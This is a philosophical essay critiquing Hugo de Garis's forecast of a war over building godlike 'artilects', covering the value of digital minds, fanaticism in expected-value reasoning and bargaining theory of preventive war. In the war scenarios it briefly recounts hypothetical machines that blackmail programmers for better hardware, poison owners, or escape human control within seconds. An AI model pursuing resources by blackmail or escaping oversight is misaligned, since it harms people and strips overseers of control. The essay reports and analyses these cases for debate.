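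Even the visitor in de Garis's story doesn't kill anything. Every bacterium survives the wand, and Einstein can't be killed if he never lives. De Garis asks whether the result is a tragedy. I think that is the right word, and he also used it in his essay for a future without artilects, but the story doesn't justify calling the refusal deicide.

### What would make the two charges equal

De Garis sets "speciecidal monsters" beside "deicidal monsters" as if the two camps were accusing each other of the same sort of crime, but he stretches the two words in different ways. "Speciecidal" exaggerates what the Cosmist does to people, which is to accept a risk that artilects will kill the human species and impose that risk on billions of living people who have not agreed to it. He still wrongs them, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has wronged the people he endangered. "Deicidal" implies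 a victim who doesn't exist, because the Terran makes certain that there will be no artilects and so endangers none.

The charges match only if failing to create a valuable being is as bad as destroying one, a premise de Garis never states. In the numbered version of his argument, it belongs between premise 5, that an artilect would be worth more than humanity, and premise 6, that refusing to build one is a kind of deicide.

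A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their outcomes, can defend the missing premise. Suppose a saboteur destroys an artilect one second after it wakes, when it would otherwise have run for a million years. Now suppose instead that he destroys it one second before it wakes, and nobody ever builds another. The two histories differ by one second of the artilect's life. If only outcomes matter, the first act can't be an enormous crime while the second is merely damage to property.

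The blog post *It's Good To Create Happy People* offers another argument for treating the two alike. Suppose creating a person can't benefit her because she would not otherwise have been around to be worse off. Then saving someone's life can't benefit her at any particular time either, because she would not otherwise have been around to be worse off during the extra years she gains. Since saving a life plainly does benefit someone, the reasoning must be flawed.

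This argument works against anyone who compares a person's wellbeing one moment at a time, but Narveson's defenders can compare whole lives. A woman who dies at thirty has a shorter life than she would have had if a doctor had saved her, and she loses those years. An artilect that is never built has no life at all, so there is no shorter life to compare with a longer one.

The saboteur is a harder case, because so much seems to depend on one second. An artilect one second old may have no plans and hardly any memories, so death may matter less to it than to one with a thousand years of projects under way. On this view, the wrong grows with the victim's attachment to its own future, rather than appearing in full when somebody switches the artilect on. Strict consequentialists won't be satisfied, since the lost future is the same size either way.

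If the premise applied to human beings, every good life that people could have created but didn't would count like a death. A couple who could have given four children good lives but stopped at two would have two deaths to answer for. So would anyone who chose to stay single but might have raised two. Even Pummer doesn't go this far. He believes there is a lot of reason to settle other planets and bring about trillions of happy lives, about as much as there would be to prevent trillions of miserable ones. But a person can have a strong reason to create someone without being a killer for failing to do it.

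Consequentialists can reduce this problem by pointing out that deaths usually bring grief, fear and broken plans, while a decision not to have a child usually doesn't. That may be enough to clear the couple of wrongdoing. It also helps the Terrans' case, since only some disappointed Cosmists would grieve for an unbuilt artilect.

The premise creates other problems for Cosmists. If failing to create a being is as bad as destroying one, then creating one should make up for destroying another, and someone could smash an artilect and build an equally good one without any loss. People who worship artilects as gods would presumably object to treating them as replaceable. The premise also makes speciecide worse, because extinction would then count as the death of everyone now alive and of all the descendants they would have had, which could be many times more people.

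A Cosmist does not need the premise. He can agree with McMahan that there is a real reason to create good lives without claiming that it is as strong as the reason not to kill. McMahan accepts that this leaves the problem of how to weigh the benefit of existence against benefits to people who exist anyway. Even a very weak reason to create might be decisive if the good at stake were as large as de Garis believes. If he is right about the artilect's value, the Terrans could be making the worse choice even if refusing to build it is not deicide.

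## Could one artilect be worth a trillion trillion human beings?

De Garis gives two figures for the worth of an artilect, both from 2001. In the essay, his own figure is a trillion trillion trillion people (10³⁶). In the manuscript, he credits the Cosmists with a figure of a trillion trillion (10²⁴), which is a trillion times smaller, and he never comments on the gap. About eight billion people are alive, so by either figure humanity's survival would count for almost nothing next to one artilect. Both times he put the word "worth" in quotation marks, and he didn't explain how he had arrived at the number.

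### How fast an artilect would be

De Garis does explain his figures for speed, which he measures in bit flips, where a bit flip is the change of a stored 0 to a 1 or back. In the 2008 paper, he reckons that a human brain has 100 billion neurons, each with about ten thousand connections, and that each connection signals at most ten times a second. Multiplying these numbers gives 10¹⁶ bit flips a second.

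For the artilect, he assumes that engineers will store one bit on each atom and that an atom can switch in a femtosecond, a thousandth of a trillionth of a second. An object the size of an apple has about 10²⁴ atoms, so it could flip about 10³⁹ bits a second, which he rounds up to 10⁴⁰. In 2001 he estimated that an asteroid has 10⁴⁰ atoms and could therefore flip 10⁵⁵ bits a second. By 2008 he had lowered the asteroid's rate to 10⁵² flips a second, without saying why.

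| Machine | Bit flips a second | Multiple of one brain |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Hand-held artilect (2008) | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁴ |
| Asteroid-sized artilect (2008) | 10⁵² | 10³⁶ |
| Asteroid-sized artilect (2001) | 10⁵⁵ | 10³⁹ |

De Garis also converts speed into human lives. Eighty years is about 2.5 billion seconds, so a brain flips roughly 10²⁵ bits in a lifetime. An artilect that flips 10⁵⁵ bits a second therefore flips as many bits each second as 10³⁰ human brains do in their lifetimes. He writes of "living the lives" of all these people, but he has calculated only the amount of switching. The artilect could live those lives only if the switching were organized to produce experiences such as falling in love or learning to swim.

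De Garis's hardware forecast was optimistic. He expected one bit per atom by about 2020, but commercial chips had not come close by then. He also relies on reversible computing, a way of calculating without erasing information, to stop so dense a machine from exploding with heat. But even if his 2001 estimate of the asteroid's computing speed was a trillion times too high, it would still outpace a brain by a factor of 10²⁷.

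### From speed to worth

The two multiples from 2008, 10²⁴ and 10³⁶, match the figures he gave in 2001 for an artilect's worth. This suggests that he based an artilect's worth on its processing speed. He never says so, and the match doesn't prove it, because he gave the multiples seven years after the figures for worth, and his 2001 asteroid was 10³⁹ times as fast as a brain. But in the essay he uses the same string of trillions for both how much more intelligent an artilect could be and how many people it would be worth.

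The manuscript contains estimates that give another way to reach 10²⁴. De Garis calculates that an asteroid could hold 10¹⁸ simulated human brains, even allowing a trillion bits for each neuron, and that its signals would travel a million times faster than ours. Multiplying these gives a trillion trillion, although he doesn't do the multiplication, and he may simply have wanted a very big number. If he did base the trillion trillion on hardware, it fits badly with his expectation that early artilects will be much smaller than asteroids, because he gives that worth to the *first* one.

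De Garis's argument from speed to worth depends on an unstated premise, that a being's value rises in proportion to how much it computes. His own writing gives reasons to doubt this. He concedes in the essay that speed and size "do not automatically equate to massive intelligence", and in 2008 he noted that the best supercomputers were close to the brain's processing rate but still far from intelligent. If value were proportional to computation, one of those supercomputers would have been worth nearly as much as a person.

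The rule gives odd results for animals too. A mouse has about 70 million neurons and a human being about 86 billion. If mouse and human neurons have similar connections, a person would be worth roughly 1,200 mice, and by this rule it would be wrong to poison 2,000 mice to save a child from a disease they carried. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, so it would be worth about three people, even though most of those neurons are in a part of the brain that helps to control movement.

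De Garis could reply that he means computation organized in the right way, and that neuroscience will show engineers how to organize it. That is a reasonable reply, but it turns the hardware figures into an upper limit on what the machine could do. How value rises below the limit is still open, and over such a range the answer makes an enormous difference. Suppose, for instance, that worth rose only with the square root of computation, so that a mind needed four times the computing to be worth twice as much. With one person set at 1, some possible rules give these results for the 2008 machines:

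| Worth rises with | Hand-held artilect | Asteroid-sized artilect |
|---|---|---|
| computation itself | 10²⁴ people | 10³⁶ people |
| its square root | a trillion people | a million trillion people |
| its fourth root | a million people | a billion people |
| its logarithm (the number of zeros) | 2.5 people | 3.25 people |

The people now alive outweigh even the asteroid-sized artilect under the fourth-root rule, but not under the square-root rule. Nothing about transistors or atoms favours one rule over another, so the Cosmist has to say what makes an artilect valuable.

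### An artilect that enjoys itself

Perhaps an artilect's life would go much better for it than ours go for us. In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gains far more happiness from whatever people give up than they lose by giving it up. When someone gives it a loaf of bread, she loses a meal, but the monster gets as much happiness as a person would from a thousand feasts. If the only aim is to maximize total happiness, people should give it everything, including their lives. Nozick thought this result was absurd and used it to attack utilitarianism. De Garis would apparently accept the sacrifice, since he considers the extinction of humanity a lesser tragedy than artilects never being built.

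In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford, write that Parfit found it difficult to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best human life. They think digital minds could make the utility monster real. They call a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into wellbeing a "super-beneficiary", partly because they find "monster" insulting to a being that might exist.

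"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes several ways a digital mind could have far more well-being than a human. It might think thousands or even millions of times faster than a person, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. It might also feel more pleasure. A few moments in a fire can end a person's chances of having children, and no single meal or sexual encounter can improve those chances as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. It also gave us boredom, which makes the tenth slice of cake less enjoyable than the first. Engineers who designed a mind from scratch could leave out these limits.

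Suppose an artilect is only as happy as a contented person from moment to moment, but thinks a million times faster and lasts for a billion years, since de Garis expects artilects to be immortal. It would experience roughly 10¹³ human lifetimes, over a thousand for every person alive. That is still a hundred billion times short of 10²⁴, and the rest would have to come from happiness more intense than any that people feel. But if happiness adds up in this way, 10¹³ lifetimes would be enough to outweigh humanity, which would support the Cosmist's case.

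All of this depends on the artilect being conscious. If it feels nothing, running it a million times faster still produces no experience. De Garis accepts that critics such as the physicist Roger Penrose may be right that computing power alone doesn't make a machine conscious. He answers that nature builds conscious beings out of molecules, so science will eventually learn to copy the process. This may be true, but it is a hope about future neuroscience, and his figures for bit flips don't support it. Shulman and Bostrom assume that machines can be conscious and ask what would follow.

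Even a conscious artilect might not be the best way to maximize welfare, because happiness and intelligence are different things. Some philosophers think a life goes well to the extent that the person's preferences are satisfied. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a designer could meet this standard by making a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. Such a mind would have everything it wanted without being godlike.

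They also ask whether a mind's welfare rises faster or more slowly than the resources it needs. If it rises faster, it makes sense to concentrate resources in a few huge minds. If it rises more slowly, it would be better to divide an asteroid among vast numbers of tiny minds, and a Cosmist who cared about welfare would have to oppose de Garis's single enormous artilect.

The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways digital minds could outweigh humanity. One digital mind might gain more than all people do, or a very large number of digital minds might do so between them. The ease of copying software supports only the second. De Garis needs the first because he says that *one* artilect is worth so many people. His asteroid with 10¹⁸ simulated brains might contain 10¹⁸ individuals, none of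 them godlike and each worth exactly as much as anyone else. Together they would have a serious moral claim on resources.

### An artilect that does great things

De Garis praises artilects for what they would know and do, and rarely mentions how happy they would be. An artilect would be "the consummate scientist", experimenting on its own matter and using what it learned to redesign itself. This sounds like perfectionism, the view that excellence and achievement are good in themselves, apart from how anyone feels.

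The best-known modern defence of that view is *Perfectionism* (1993), by the Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka. According to Shulman and Bostrom, Hurka and John Tasioulas later proposed that an achievement is more valuable the more it exercises practical reason. The best achievements involve reaching a difficult goal through a plan with many parts, each with its own smaller plans, so building a cathedral is a greater achievement than building a sandcastle. A machine that never got tired or distracted could carry out far more elaborate plans than any architect.

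To measure the difference, de Garis assumes that human knowledge doubles every ten years and calculates how many bits ten billion people would flip in that time. His asteroid flips 10²⁰ times as many in one second. But flipping more bits doesn't always produce more knowledge. A mathematician can recheck the same proof many times without discovering anything new. Much of science also consists of waiting for a cell to divide or a spacecraft to arrive. An artilect could run its own experiments, but thinking faster wouldn't make a ten-year experiment finish in a second.

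De Garis says in his bacteria story that people are as unable to appreciate an artilect's greatest works as a mouse is to study relativity. If so, he can't know that those works would be worth a trillion trillion human lives, because he couldn't appreciate them either. A mouse can't tell a page of Einstein from a page of random symbols, and a person might be equally unable to tell an artilect's masterpiece from its doodles or from a long string of the digits of pi.

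The Cosmist can reply that people often have good reason to admire what they can't follow. Hardly anyone understands Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but mathematicians do, and they have earned some trust. Perhaps a series of minds, each slightly cleverer than the last, could vouch for an artilect in the same way, or an artilect could earn trust by curing diseases and making predictions that people can check. This would be good evidence of its intelligence but weaker evidence that its private projects mattered, because each mind in the series might care about slightly different things from the one before, and these differences can add up over a long series.

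The Cosmist can also point out that mice can't appreciate music and apes can't appreciate calculus, so it would be a strange coincidence if humans could appreciate every good thing. That seems right, but people wrote the list of good things and naturally put what they like at the top. The argument makes it plausible that artilects would have goods of their own, but it gives no idea of what those goods are worth in human lives.

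Few people would sacrifice lives for excellence, even when they understand the excellence well. Most would carry the attendant out of a burning museum before saving a Rembrandt, or even a hundred Rembrandts. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), used Nietzsche as an example of an extreme perfectionist, who thought humanity should work to produce great individuals and that everyone else's value came from contributing to this. De Garis's Cosmists would be extreme in the same way, with artilects in place of great individuals. A more moderate perfectionist could want artilects very much and still refuse to sacrifice people to build them.

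### An artilect that ranks above persons

A third possibility is that an artilect would have a higher moral status than a person, meaning that it would count for more regardless of how well its life was going. Most people think it is worse to kill a human being than a pig, even if the pig is happier. Perhaps an artilect would stand above us as we supposedly stand above pigs. Shulman and Bostrom call such a being a "super-patient". They cite the American philosopher Shelly Kagan, who thinks that the same interest, such as avoiding pain, matters more in a being of higher status.

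In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan argued against moral ranks higher than personhood. He treats personhood as a threshold. Someone who can reason about what to do and answer for it is a person, and getting better at these things doesn't make her more of one. The voting age is a similar threshold, since a citizen of fifty doesn't get more votes than a citizen of twenty. McMahan also uses a threshold in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). Below it, how wrong it is to kill an animal depends on how much the animal stands to lose, but above it, everyone is owed equal respect.

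These thresholds keep people from being ranked by intelligence. If moral status kept rising with intelligence, murdering a professor would be worse than murdering a cleaner, and hardly anyone believes that. Anyone who ranks artilects above people because they are more intelligent must therefore explain why the same reasoning doesn't rank some people above others.

The obvious explanation is a second threshold of moral status, so far above the first that every human being falls below it. Wilson (2012), in *Persons, post-persons and thresholds*, discusses an argument for something like this from the philosopher David DeGrazia. If people are justified in thinking that they have a higher status than animals, DeGrazia argues, then "post-persons", beings far beyond us, would be equally justified in thinking that they had a higher status than people. Wilson points out that this presupposes that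 Buchanan is wrong to assume that all persons are morally equal. Buchanan's assumption is convenient for us, because it draws the line where it puts us at the top.

But DeGrazia may not need higher moral status to say that we would owe post-persons more. *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* (Douglas, 2012) describes a model, tentatively defended by DeGrazia, in which all sentient beings have the same status but some have more or stronger interests. On this model, one should normally save a human being rather than a dog, but only because the human being has more at stake. An artilect's claim on us would then depend on its interests, and the argument would again be about welfare.

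The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks that post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than ours, are possible, and concludes that creating them would be wrong. One of his reasons is that they might be entitled to sacrifice ordinary people for their own great benefit. De Garis starts from a similar thought and draws the opposite conclusion. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to Agar's view that post-persons are possible but denies that creating them would be wrong. As the title suggests, the harm to ordinary people might be compensated, or justified by a greater good.

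Status is an odd basis for de Garis's figure. People who rank humans above pigs don't usually say how many pigs equal one human, and many would say that no number does. If artilects stood above us in that way, 10²⁴ would be far too low. A being's status also governs how others may treat it once it exists, but gives them no obvious reason to create it. Even someone who ranks a baby above any number of pigs has no duty to kill pigs so that a couple can afford a child.

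### Eight billion lives for one

Even if an artilect would have more welfare, or more excellence, than all of humanity, it wouldn't follow that anyone may exchange humanity for it. Rawls complained that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". It makes sense for a woman to endure pain at the dentist because she later has healthier teeth. If somebody else got the benefit, nothing would make up for her pain. Similarly, an artilect's billion happy years would not compensate any of the people whose deaths made room for it.

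Defenders of adding up different people's interests answer that societies routinely impose losses on some people to benefit others. Governments build motorways knowing that people will die on them. And if it were never right to add up interests, there would seem to be no reason to save five drowning swimmers rather than one.

Philosophers have looked for a middle position. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station, getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him at once, because no single viewer loses anything comparable. On this view, we must compare people's claims one at a time, so small losses to millions can't add up to outweigh a large loss to one person.

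This principle usually protects an individual against a crowd, but here it may support sacrificing humanity, because the artilect would be in Jones's position. An existing artilect that could lose 10¹³ happy lifetimes would have a stronger claim than any single human being, who has only one to lose, and the humans couldn't add their claims together. But an artilect that nobody has built has no claims. The Terrans can therefore use Scanlon's reasoning to resist building artilects, but they would be unwise to rely on it once one exists.

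Another objection is that extra welfare matters less when it goes to someone who already has a great deal. A hot meal does more good to a hungry person than to a well-fed one, and many philosophers think that even an equal gain in wellbeing matters more for the worse off. But even if value rose only with the square root of welfare, an artilect with a trillion trillion times a person's welfare would still count for a trillion people, more than are alive today. It would count for less than humanity only if extra welfare lost importance much faster, or if there were a ceiling on how much one life can count. A ceiling has the awkward implication that another billion years of happiness would add nothing for an artilect that had reached it.

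Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the two sides could share. If super-beneficiaries got 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans got 0.01 per cent, someone who cared only about total welfare would lose almost nothing. People would still get most of what they could want, because the world would be so much richer. This sensible compromise won't satisfy anyone who simply adds up welfare. If giving everything to an artilect produced 10²⁴ units of value, where one unit is the value of a human life, the human share would reduce the total by about 10²⁰ units, still over ten billion times the number of people alive. Shulman and Bostrom recommend sharing partly because they think nobody should be that confident in one moral theory.

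Many people would reject the exchange without comparing the numbers. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use her organs to save five others. Some people who accept this rule make exceptions when enough is at stake, such as when killing one innocent person is the only way to save a million. A Cosmist could claim that an artilect worth 10²⁴ human lives is more than enough. But the usual exceptions are for preventing disasters. Almost nobody thinks the surgeon may kill a patient to bring about a wonderful symphony, and the killing doesn't seem any more acceptable if the symphony is better.

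### One chance in 125 trillion

De Garis's figure is most alarming when combined with probabilities. Suppose a laboratory had a button that would kill all eight billion people now alive and slightly raise the chance that one artilect would come into existence. How much would that chance have to rise for pressing the button to be worthwhile?

A common rule for decisions of this kind is to maximize expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If an artilect is worth 10²⁴ people, the expected gain from the button is 10²⁴ times the rise in probability, and the loss is 8 × 10⁹ lives. The two are equal when the rise is 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, or one chance in 125 trillion, which is less likely than throwing heads 46 times in a row. With the essay's figure of 10³⁶, the break-even point is one chance in 125 trillion trillion.

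De Garis doesn't propose any such button, and a Cosmist would have a reason not to press it, because living people might build an artilect themselves. If they have a one per cent chance of doing so, killing them removes that chance, and the button would have to raise the probability by more than one percentage point to make up for it. So by this calculation the Cosmist should keep people alive, but almost entirely because they are useful for building artilects, since their own eight billion lives barely affect the result.

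The calculation also leaves out the chance that the artilect will suffer. A mind that can be a trillion trillion times happier than a person can presumably suffer on the same scale. If so, the case for building it depends on the chance of a blissful artilect minus the chance of a wretched one. A Cosmist who wanted to press the button would need to know that difference to about fifteen decimal places, and nobody knows either chance to even one decimal place. Shulman and Bostrom, who take superhuman happiness seriously, also consider it extremely important to prevent superhuman misery.

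Decision theorists call this kind of reasoning fanaticism. On a fanatical view, however good a certain outcome is, and however small the chance of winning a prize, the gamble is better if the prize is large enough, though still finite. In *Summary*, Harris gives the example of someone with £1,500 to donate. She can give it to a charity that distributes mosquito nets and very likely save a life, or to a project that wants to simulate brains so that valuable lives can continue indefinitely. The project is probably physically impossible, but it has the higher expected value if the prize is large enough.

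Most people would buy the nets. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that refusing ever to be fanatical is harder to justify than it looks. People who refuse must turn down exchanges that seem obviously good, and must either give different answers to choices with the same structure or react absurdly to tiny differences in probability. In many cases, they must also decline to rank two gambles the way they already know they would with more information.

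In Hayden Wilkinson's strangest example, somebody avoids fanaticism by putting an upper limit on how much value the whole history of the world can have. Any new good then adds less the closer history already is to the limit. So before deciding between the nets and the simulated brains, she may need to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were, even though she can't affect them.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas reached a less comfortable conclusion in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021). They imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9 per cent chance of giving you ten years. He keeps making new offers, each for ten times as many years at 99.9 per cent of the previous chance. Each exchange looks like a good bargain, but after 50,000 of them you have given up a certain year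 of life for almost no chance of living any longer.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has one of three unpleasant implications. If the theory is reckless, one should make every exchange through to the end. If it is timid, one should at some point turn down an immense improvement because of a minute extra risk. Otherwise, each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

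Other philosophers, among them Bradley Monton, would ignore probabilities below some very low level. This fits how people behave, since people don't stay indoors for fear of meteorites. But it is hard to say where to set that level, and small chances can add up. In a lottery with a trillion tickets, each ticket has a negligible chance of winning, but one of them will win.

Wilkinson's argument doesn't help a Cosmist much, because fanaticism implies only that *some* finite prize would be large enough, not that an artilect is. The devil's exchanges start with the certain survival of eight billion people, and each one multiplies the value by ten but slightly lowers the chance of getting it. After about fourteen exchanges the prize is worth 10²⁴ people, and the chance of getting it is still over 98 per cent. Someone who was willing to make these exchanges, and no worse ones, would never bet humanity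 on one chance in 125 trillion of a single artilect. To justify that bet, a Cosmist has to maximize expected value strictly, which is a much stronger commitment than fanaticism.

Rejecting fanaticism wouldn't refute the Cosmists either, because de Garis thinks the chance of building an artilect is high, not tiny. Suppose pressing the button raised the probability of an artilect by a half. Pressing it would then break even if an artilect were worth only 16 billion people. The lower of de Garis's two figures is more than sixty trillion times larger. A Cosmist could therefore use a far lower figure than de Garis does and reach the same conclusion. But he would still have to explain why one artilect is worth twice as much as everyone alive, and he can't do that by counting its bit flips.

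## Would a war over artilects happen, and would it kill billions?

A Cosmist may act on his figures even if he can't justify them, and a Terran who expects this may attack first. In 2001 de Garis called a major war between the camps "almost certain" in the second half of this century. His confidence has varied since, even within a single paper. In the abstract of his 2008 paper, he says the war will kill billions, but in the body he calls the war "likely" in one place and says only that it "may" happen in another.

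A war over very powerful AI is possible, and it could kill billions, because existing weapons can. But de Garis's reasons don't make it almost certain, and his graph of war deaths produces very different results depending on which wars it includes.

### From cleaning robots to a first strike

In the scenario in de Garis's 2008 paper, molecular-scale tools let scientists find out how the brain works, and companies use this knowledge to build household robots that get smarter every year. Owners start asking how smart the robots will become, and the argument spreads from engineers to the general public. Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg parties form. As the gap between robots and people narrows, alarm turns to panic, and people begin murdering the heads of brain-building companies and burning robot factories.

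The Terrans then seize the world government that de Garis expects by mid-century and begin a purge meant to kill millions of Cosmists and Cyborgs. The Cosmists expected this and have armed themselves, so they strike back at once. De Garis told Bayley that he rejects the *Terminator* story of humans against machines, because he thinks people will become frightened before the machines get really smart.

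The 2001 manuscript has a longer version. The public puts up with clever machines until one does something terrible. A household robot might poison its owners, or a network of machines might blackmail its programmers into giving it better hardware. Governments then ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. De Garis imagines that Japan might hold out for a while because so much of its wealth would depend on robots, but he expects every country to adopt Terran policies eventually. Committed Cosmists lose their university jobs, and the authorities spy on them at home.

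A few hundred Cosmists then set up a secret colony on an asteroid, disguised as a mining company or perhaps a religious order. They build artilects there, along with weapons such as a plague of tiny machines that destroys human brains. When the Terrans find out, each side threatens to annihilate the other. De Garis thinks either side could win the war that follows, but he expects new Cosmists to try again after each defeat until they succeed. He had told *Wired* much the same story in the 1990s. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarized that interview and contrasted it with the roboticist Hans Moravec's forecast that machines in space would leave the earth alone for some time.

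Some details of de Garis's story affect whether billions would die, though he calls the asteroid story speculative and says the details don't matter much because many routes lead to gigadeath. In the 2008 version, two armed camps fight over the earth. In the 2001 version, the Terrans already govern the whole planet and have only a few hundred enemies, so billions die only if those few hundred people have a weapon powerful enough to kill that many.

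Both versions also require a long period in which machines are clever enough to frighten people but not to take over. De Garis concedes that if machines rapidly surpassed human intelligence, they could escape human control in seconds, making the debate irrelevant before anyone fought over it. If they improved without hurting anybody, he thinks the public would grudgingly accept them.

### The closing window

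The Terrans strike first because they would have no chance against finished artilects. Political scientists call this a preventive war, a war that one side starts because it expects to be weaker later.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational leaders would fight a war. Fighting destroys lives and property, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war produces. If one country has an 80 per cent chance of conquering a disputed province, a deal that gives it about 80 per cent of the province should suit both countries better than fighting. De Garis explains the war he predicts mostly by how bitterly the camps will hate each other, but people who hate each other can still prefer a deal to losing their cities.

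In Fearon's explanation of preventive war, the side growing stronger can't make a believable promise to behave well in future, because nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong enough. The weakening side knows this and attacks while it still can. It needn't be mistaken about anything or think its rival is wicked. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise after Russia had become stronger. Robert Powell later argued, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), that large and rapid shifts of power lie behind several kinds of war, including preventive war.

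Artilects would shift power more than any army has. Some invented numbers, loosely based on Fearon's model, illustrate how strong the Terrans' motive to attack could be. Suppose the Terrans value the whole human future at 100. While the Cosmists are still building, they can offer the Terrans everything they ask for, but those few years are worth only 5. After that, the artilect decides what people get. Suppose it leaves them nothing. If the Terrans attack now, they have an 80 per cent chance of winning and keeping the full 100. Attacking is therefore worth 80 minus the harm they would suffer in the war, so they should attack unless that harm is greater than 75.

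The motive to attack weakens if the artilect might be harmless. If there is an even chance that it would leave people alone, waiting is worth 5 plus half of the remaining 95, or 52.5, and attacking makes sense only if the loss from the war is less than 27.5.

A war that killed billions of people, most of them Terrans, would probably be worse than that. De Garis's predictions therefore undermine each other, because the surer the Terrans are that the Cosmists will respond with gigadeath, the less reason they have to strike. They would have to believe that a surprise attack could prevent the response, so the war in his scenario begins with a miscalculation. Such a mistake is quite possible. Fearon's other main explanation of war is that each side has reason to hide or exaggerate what it knows about its own strength, and in de Garis's scenario the asteroid colony keeps its weapon secret until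 the Terrans discover what it is building.

### What would have to fail

Bargaining between the camps would fail if the Cosmists could not prove that they had stopped. This is plausible if, as de Garis supposes, someone might build an artilect in a basement with molecular tools. Hiding the work would be harder if it took enormous data centres. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, notes that outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images, though they can't easily tell what it is running.

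The Cosmists would also have to be unable or unwilling to give up some of their future power. Fearon points out that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by doing so. In older European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. The Cosmists could put their computers under joint control and let Terran inspectors hold the off switch, but this would reassure the Terrans only while the machines were too weak to get around it.

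De Garis treats the choice as binary, which seems to rule out compromise. Fearon doubts that many disputes are indivisible, since the parties can usually trade one issue for another, take turns or draw lots. Cosmists and Terrans could bargain over how intelligent machines may become, how long to wait and what tests to require first. A Terran who refuses to accept any risk would reject every such deal. But the public in de Garis's story keeps buying smarter robots until one hurts somebody, so most people there seem willing to accept some risk in return for help with housework.

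Finally, war would require that nobody could enforce a deal. Fearon compares hostile states to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but have no sheriff to stop either from shooting the other in the back. In his 2008 scenario, de Garis expects a world government, which could inspect laboratories and punish cheats on behalf of both camps. He then has the Terrans capture that government in a coup, which removes this protection. A coup is possible, but it is one more event that would have to happen for his forecast to come true.

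*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) applies the same reasoning to rival countries and argues that a race to build superintelligence could start a war between the United States and China. The race makes sense only if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and that prospect gives the losing side a reason to attack before the race ends.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give reasons to doubt that a government would attack a rival's AI programme. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop the programme, and bombing the data centres of a country with nuclear weapons is extremely dangerous. They nevertheless think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI systems were clearly improving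 themselves very quickly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use superintelligence to dominate them. Reassurance seems hard if the rivals are already certain that it would, but it might prevent an attack if they are unsure.

In a war between great powers over AI, both governments may want the machine. China, for example, might have no objection to superintelligence but attack an American laboratory because Americans would control what it built. Governments have often fought to stop a rival from becoming too powerful, and they could do so again without any dispute between Terrans and Cosmists. So even a good argument that AI could cause such a war does little to support de Garis's forecast of a war over whether humanity should build godlike machines.

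### Killing millions to save billions

De Garis has the Terrans argue that killing a few million Cosmists would be justified if it saved billions of people. He compares this with Stalin, who accepted about 100,000 dead or injured soldiers for every major city his army took from the Nazis in eastern Europe. The comparison gives the Terrans little support, because Stalin was sacrificing his own soldiers to defeat an army that had invaded his country, whereas the Terrans would be killing people who had not yet attacked anyone.

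Still, the Terrans have a better case than a Cosmist who would sacrifice humanity to create something wonderful, because the Terrans want to prevent a disaster. Whether that aim justifies killing depends on the usual conditions for self-defence.

One condition is liability. In *Killing in War* (2009), McMahan argues that people become liable to defensive killing when they are morally responsible for an unjust threat to others. An engineer who ignores people's objections and is about to switch on a machine that may exterminate everyone plausibly meets this condition. But many Cosmists would build nothing. A retired teacher who raises her hand in favor of artilects at the end of a lecture isn't threatening anybody. The purge would also include Cyborgs, and de Garis's most vivid example of a Cyborg is a newborn baby who isn't responsible for anything, but whose mother has had a computing implant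 put into its brain. Since only a few hundred people build artilects in the asteroid story, a purge of "a few million" would mostly kill people who had no part in the work.

Killing must also be necessary. If the Terrans are strong enough to take over the world government, they can arrest the engineers and confiscate their computers. If they are too weak for that, they may also be too weak to win a war against opponents who are expecting one. A distant colony is the hardest case, because the Terrans might be able to destroy it but not board it. Even then, de Garis expects a new generation of Cosmists to appear within a few decades, so the killing would only delay the threat.

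It seems too strict to require, as some people would, that defenders wait until an attack is about to happen. If a kidnapper plans to kill his prisoner next week and tonight is her only chance to stop him, she may act tonight. The Terrans could make the same argument, but they would need good evidence that their chance to act really was running out.

The harm from a first strike must be in proportion to the danger. Suppose a strike would certainly kill five million people. With eight billion people alive, it would save more lives than it took, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than one in 1,600. That test is easy to pass, but de Garis expects the Cosmists to strike back. If the resulting war killed four billion people, the strike would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than fifty percentage points.

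A Terran could again make the test easier to pass by counting all the future generations that extinction would prevent. But he would then be making the same kind of calculation as the Cosmist with the button, and if he counted enough future people, almost any massacre would pass the test.

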